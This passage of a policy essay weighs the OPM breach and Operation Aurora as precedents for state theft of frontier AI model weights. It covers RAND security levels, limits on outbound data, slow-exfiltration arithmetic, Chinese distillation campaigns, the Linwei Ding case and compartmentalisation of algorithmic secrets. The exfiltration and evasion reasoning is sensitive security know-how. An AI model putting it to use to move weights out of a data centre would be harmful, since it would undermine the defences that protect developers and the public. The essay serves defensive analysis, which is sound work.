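Later accounts have often attributed the breach to the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national accused of supplying Sakula, malware used in the OPM breach and other intrusions. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking and returned to China in 2019 after a judge sentenced him to time served. His conviction links Sakula to a Chinese supplier, but it does not show that he took part in the OPM theft or that the state directed it.

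As with Aurora, the nature of the stolen data strengthens the case for Chinese state involvement. Criminals could have used the Social Security numbers for fraud, but experts had not seen the data for sale by July 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015). Sellers who claimed to have it were offering data from other breaches. This evidence makes Chinese state involvement very likely, and Clapper's statement makes the attribution firmer than Aurora's.

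China's foreign ministry said in June 2015 that speculation about Chinese involvement was neither "responsible nor scientific", and in July it called for an end to "groundless accusations". In December the state news agency Xinhua reported that a Chinese investigation had found that the breach was a criminal case, not a state operation.

### What became of the data

Most of what officials and experts have said about the use of the files describes what China could do with them. For example, the suggestion that China was building a database of federal employees was an inference from the kind of data stolen. OPM said in July 2015 that it had no information suggesting misuse (*OPM Announces Steps to Protect Federal Workers and Others From Cyber Threats*, 2015, reprinted in the US Navy magazine CHIPS).

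The *Washington Post* reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. This is the clearest reported consequence of the breach. According to Krebs on Security, the CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers would be missing from OPM's files. China could compare the files with a list of supposed diplomats at the embassy and suspect anyone who did not appear in them. The withdrawal was a real loss for the United States, but it does not prove that China made the comparison.

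Some observers worried that the attackers had altered records as well as copying them. A source in the intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether the attackers could have granted clearances to people they had recruited. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence in 2015 that anyone had changed or fabricated files, but OPM's missing logs make it harder to be certain. It is also unclear whether the Operation Aurora attackers altered Google's source code.

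### Why Washington saw it as ordinary espionage

Clapper did not treat the theft as a violation of international norms. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he said, adding that he did not think the United States would hesitate given the same opportunity.

His remark reflected American policy. The US government accepts that all countries spy for national security, but it considers stealing from companies to help competitors at home illegitimate and says it does not do this. It responds to national-security spying mainly with counterintelligence and to commercial theft with criminal law. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking five American firms and a labour union for commercial advantage. The Congressional Research Service thought similar charges over the OPM breach were unlikely because the government appeared to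 see it as intelligence-gathering.

China and the United States wrote this distinction into an agreement on 25 September 2015, two days after OPM raised its count of stolen fingerprints. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would use hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not prohibit hacking another government to learn about its employees, so the OPM theft would not have violated it even if it had been in force in 2014.

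Aurora would have been harder to classify. The agreement would not have covered the search for activists' emails or for surveillance orders, which served political and intelligence purposes. It would have covered the theft of Google's source code if the Chinese government had supported it to help a Chinese company, but not if the attackers wanted to find flaws they could use to spy on Google's users. The public evidence does not show which aim they had.

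## How well the two precedents fit AI model weights

The two breaches prove that skilled hackers can steal valuable data from a leading technology company and from a government agency, but they do not show how often such attempts succeed. The public record omits most failed attempts, which makes attackers look more successful than they are, and every theft that nobody noticed, which makes theft look rarer than it is. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Nobody knows how many failures or thefts are missing, so there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

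Even a low success rate might not reassure a company that expects many attempts. If five independent operations each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the next and attackers learn from failure. But RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, its second-highest class of attack, across all their targets.

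### Which class of attack the breaches resemble

RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop OC5 operations, the few that the strongest states give top priority. Neither the OPM breach nor Operation Aurora looks like an OC5 operation.

The second OPM intruder logged in with a contractor's password, at a time when almost nobody at the agency needed more than a password to log in. RAND's OC3 class, ten experienced professionals working for several months, could plausibly have done that. If the two OPM intrusions were parts of one campaign, its length and coordination would suggest OC4. Aurora probably also falls between OC3 and OC4. The attackers exploited an unpatched browser flaw and knew which developers they wanted, but they also went after at least twenty other companies. A state pursuing one of its few top priorities would be more likely to concentrate on a single target.

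These estimates describe the capabilities the attackers visibly needed, but they may have had much greater ones. OPM's login controls and logging fell short of even RAND's lowest security level, so a more capable attacker would have had no reason to use its best tools there. The breaches therefore can't show whether SL5, or any other defense, would stop China.

The two breaches are better evidence for RAND's lower security levels, where several measures address the weaknesses the attackers used. SL1 includes multifactor login, which OPM lacked. SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. It also allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights, whereas about 8,000 engineers could use one of Google's code servers at the time of Aurora. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some thought the weights could be secure only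 if at most a few dozen people could reach them, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### What a thief could do with the goods

| Stolen goods | What the thief needs to use them | How long they stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Engineers who understand it, and data centres to run a similar service | Until the owner changes the code or fixes its flaws |
| Personal files | Analysts, and intelligence officers to act on what they find | Up to decades |
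| Model weights | Enough chips to run the model | Until better models are available |
| Algorithmic secrets | Chips, data and engineers to train new models | Until rivals find the same technique or a better one |

Stolen weights would take less work to use than the material stolen in either precedent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, points out that a thief with the weights can run and adapt a frontier model without any further research. Google's source code would not have let anyone run Google, and analysts would need a long time to work through the OPM files on 21.5 million people.

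The victims in the earlier cases could also act to limit the damage afterwards. Google strengthened the login system whose code the attackers had probably copied, and the CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing. An AI company that discovered a theft could warn others and protect its next model, but it could not change or recall the stolen copy. In this respect, the theft of model weights is more dangerous than the precedents suggest. But the danger would not last as long, because a stolen model loses its advantage as newer ones appear, while the fingerprints taken from OPM never change.

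### How long the file takes to leave

Weights are larger than code or personal files and so take longer to steal, which makes them easier to protect in this one respect. A one-terabyte file would take about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 11.6 days at one megabyte (a million bytes) per second.

A patient thief could go much more slowly. The second OPM intruder logged in 343 days before the agency noticed. In that time, a thief could remove a terabyte at an average of 34 kilobytes per second, and a security team could easily miss such a small flow in a large company's traffic.

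RAND therefore proposes that SL4 systems physically limit how much data can leave the system holding the weights, for example with low-bandwidth cables, so that security does not rely on someone noticing a theft. It suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size, although it says the right figure needs more research. At that rate a thief would need 20 years to extract a full copy, or two years if they could compress it to a tenth of its size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit works against any method of attack because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connections. The limit does not protect against someone carrying a disk out of the building, or against theft of a second copy kept somewhere less secure.

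Limits on outbound data also restrict customers' answers, which have to leave by the same route. A limit of five per cent of a terabyte a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of uncompressed text per second, shared by everyone using that system. A popular chatbot needs far more. RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

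Later proposals try to make limits on outgoing data less burdensome. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that, because text compresses much better than weights, the most capable model could send very short answers to a weaker model, which would write out the full text for the user. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends keeping systems that need large amounts of data inside the protected area and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. Anthropic already restricts outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

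### Would a government protect the weights better?

The OPM breach counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that companies cannot keep their models from a determined state without government help. The government failed to protect the files it uses to decide who gets a security clearance, and clearances are among the measures he recommends for AI researchers. Clearing thousands of researchers would put similar personal details into government records, where a foreign service might steal them too.

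Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that only the government has the necessary infrastructure, expertise and powers, including the power to vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. He would also draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack. His argument has some force, because OPM was a personnel office with a small security budget, and nobody proposes putting it in charge of AI models. But specialist agencies have failed too. RAND's examples of severe breaches include those of the National Security Agency and of the CIA, whose hacking tools WikiLeaks obtained.

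RAND's conclusion is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, because the national security community can help without a government project. Government help could be necessary, but the OPM breach shows that government involvement does not bring good security by itself. Much depends on which agency helps and what it contributes.

Neither breach is good evidence that companies need this help. Aschenbrenner himself thinks private companies could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage, and the methods used at Google and OPM were closer to that than to an OC5 operation. His claim depends more on the unnamed expert's view that a crash programme by private companies would probably fail, and RAND's judgement about SL5 gives it some support.

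### What has happened to AI companies

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet, as most of the companies hit by Aurora did. In the publicly known incidents, either the thief was not a state or the stolen material was not frontier model weights.

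The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, so the theft was of algorithmic secrets at most. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI or the public.

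The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's, the Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cites. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The material described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first thefts he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own company in China.

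A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, but he upheld the trade-secret convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the restitution as nearly $190,000. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the case, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

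The outcome supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of company security more than his warnings about Chinese intelligence. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Yet it went on for about eleven months at Google, which had spent more than a decade improving its defences after Aurora. Those improvements mainly hindered outsiders, and Ding already had access.

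By RAND's count, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024 without a break-in. Meta's model appeared online in 2023 after the company gave it to selected researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in 2024 after Mistral gave it to early customers. The leaks resemble the OPM breach in that the weak point was an outside party with legitimate access.

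### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known campaign by Chinese companies involves distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes how the companies had collected billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies shared subscriptions bought in bulk among teams of developers, and used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users.

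The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. The advisory attributes the work to companies, not to an intelligence service. Some of its details also need correcting. It dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models involved, and these came out in August and September 2025.

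RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because its report covers imitation of the weights as well as theft. But distillation requires different defences. A bandwidth limit that would hold back a terabyte of weights may do little to stop it, because a billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes and are sent as answers to what look like ordinary customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI instead advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive so that the data is less useful for training.

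### Techniques are harder to guard than weights

Aurora resembles the theft of algorithmic secrets more than the theft of weights. Like algorithmic secrets, the source code targeted in Aurora takes up little space, and many engineers need it for their daily work. RAND left algorithmic secrets out of its 2024 report but covered them in a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Drawing on 20 experts and a review of published work, they identified 44 attack vectors and defined five security levels to match the five classes of attacker in the 2024 report.

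The later report keeps most of the attack vectors from the earlier one and adds six, including former employees, watching someone's screen, and drawing information out of staff in conversation. The experts considered human intelligence, the use of people as sources, the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The OPM files could help a foreign intelligence service recruit human sources, but only among AI researchers who had undergone a federal background check.

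Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret. At the second level, staff informally share secrets only with those who need to know them. By the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face strict rules on travel and remote work. The fifth adds isolated facilities and on-site living quarters. The experts agreed on the basic measures, and few disputed that the strictest would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the added security was worth it. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from intelligence work thought them essential against states.

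The companies' public commitments have been more limited. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Those exclusions covered the kind of state operation Aschenbrenner fears most and, potentially, a more capable insider than Ding. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised the same year, used RAND's levels as a reference and recommended stronger security for more dangerous capabilities.

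### How much would a theft matter?

If Chinese companies are only months behind and can distil American models, stealing the weights might gain them little. They would save months of work and some training costs, but then the stolen model would fall behind. A state might reasonably decide that this was not worth an OC5 operation, especially if discovery could lead to sanctions or retaliation. On this view, American companies should worry more about distillation and the theft of algorithmic secrets, which can improve every later model.

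Distillation, however, copies only part of what a model can do. The rival must still train its own model, and the developer can close accounts or degrade the model's answers. Outsiders cannot distill an unreleased model, but a thief could still take its weights. That model might be able to do AI research, which is the kind whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most. If it greatly accelerated progress, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it is today. A copy without safeguards would also be dangerous in the hands of a small state or criminal group that could not catch up any other way.

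How much a theft matters therefore depends mainly on which model is stolen. The case for defences against the strongest states is fairly weak for a model that is already on sale and has close rivals, unless it has dangerous abilities that its safeguards normally block. The case is much stronger for an unreleased model that can speed up AI research. RAND expects some of the strongest defences to take years to build, so a company would have to start before it knew which kind of model it would have.
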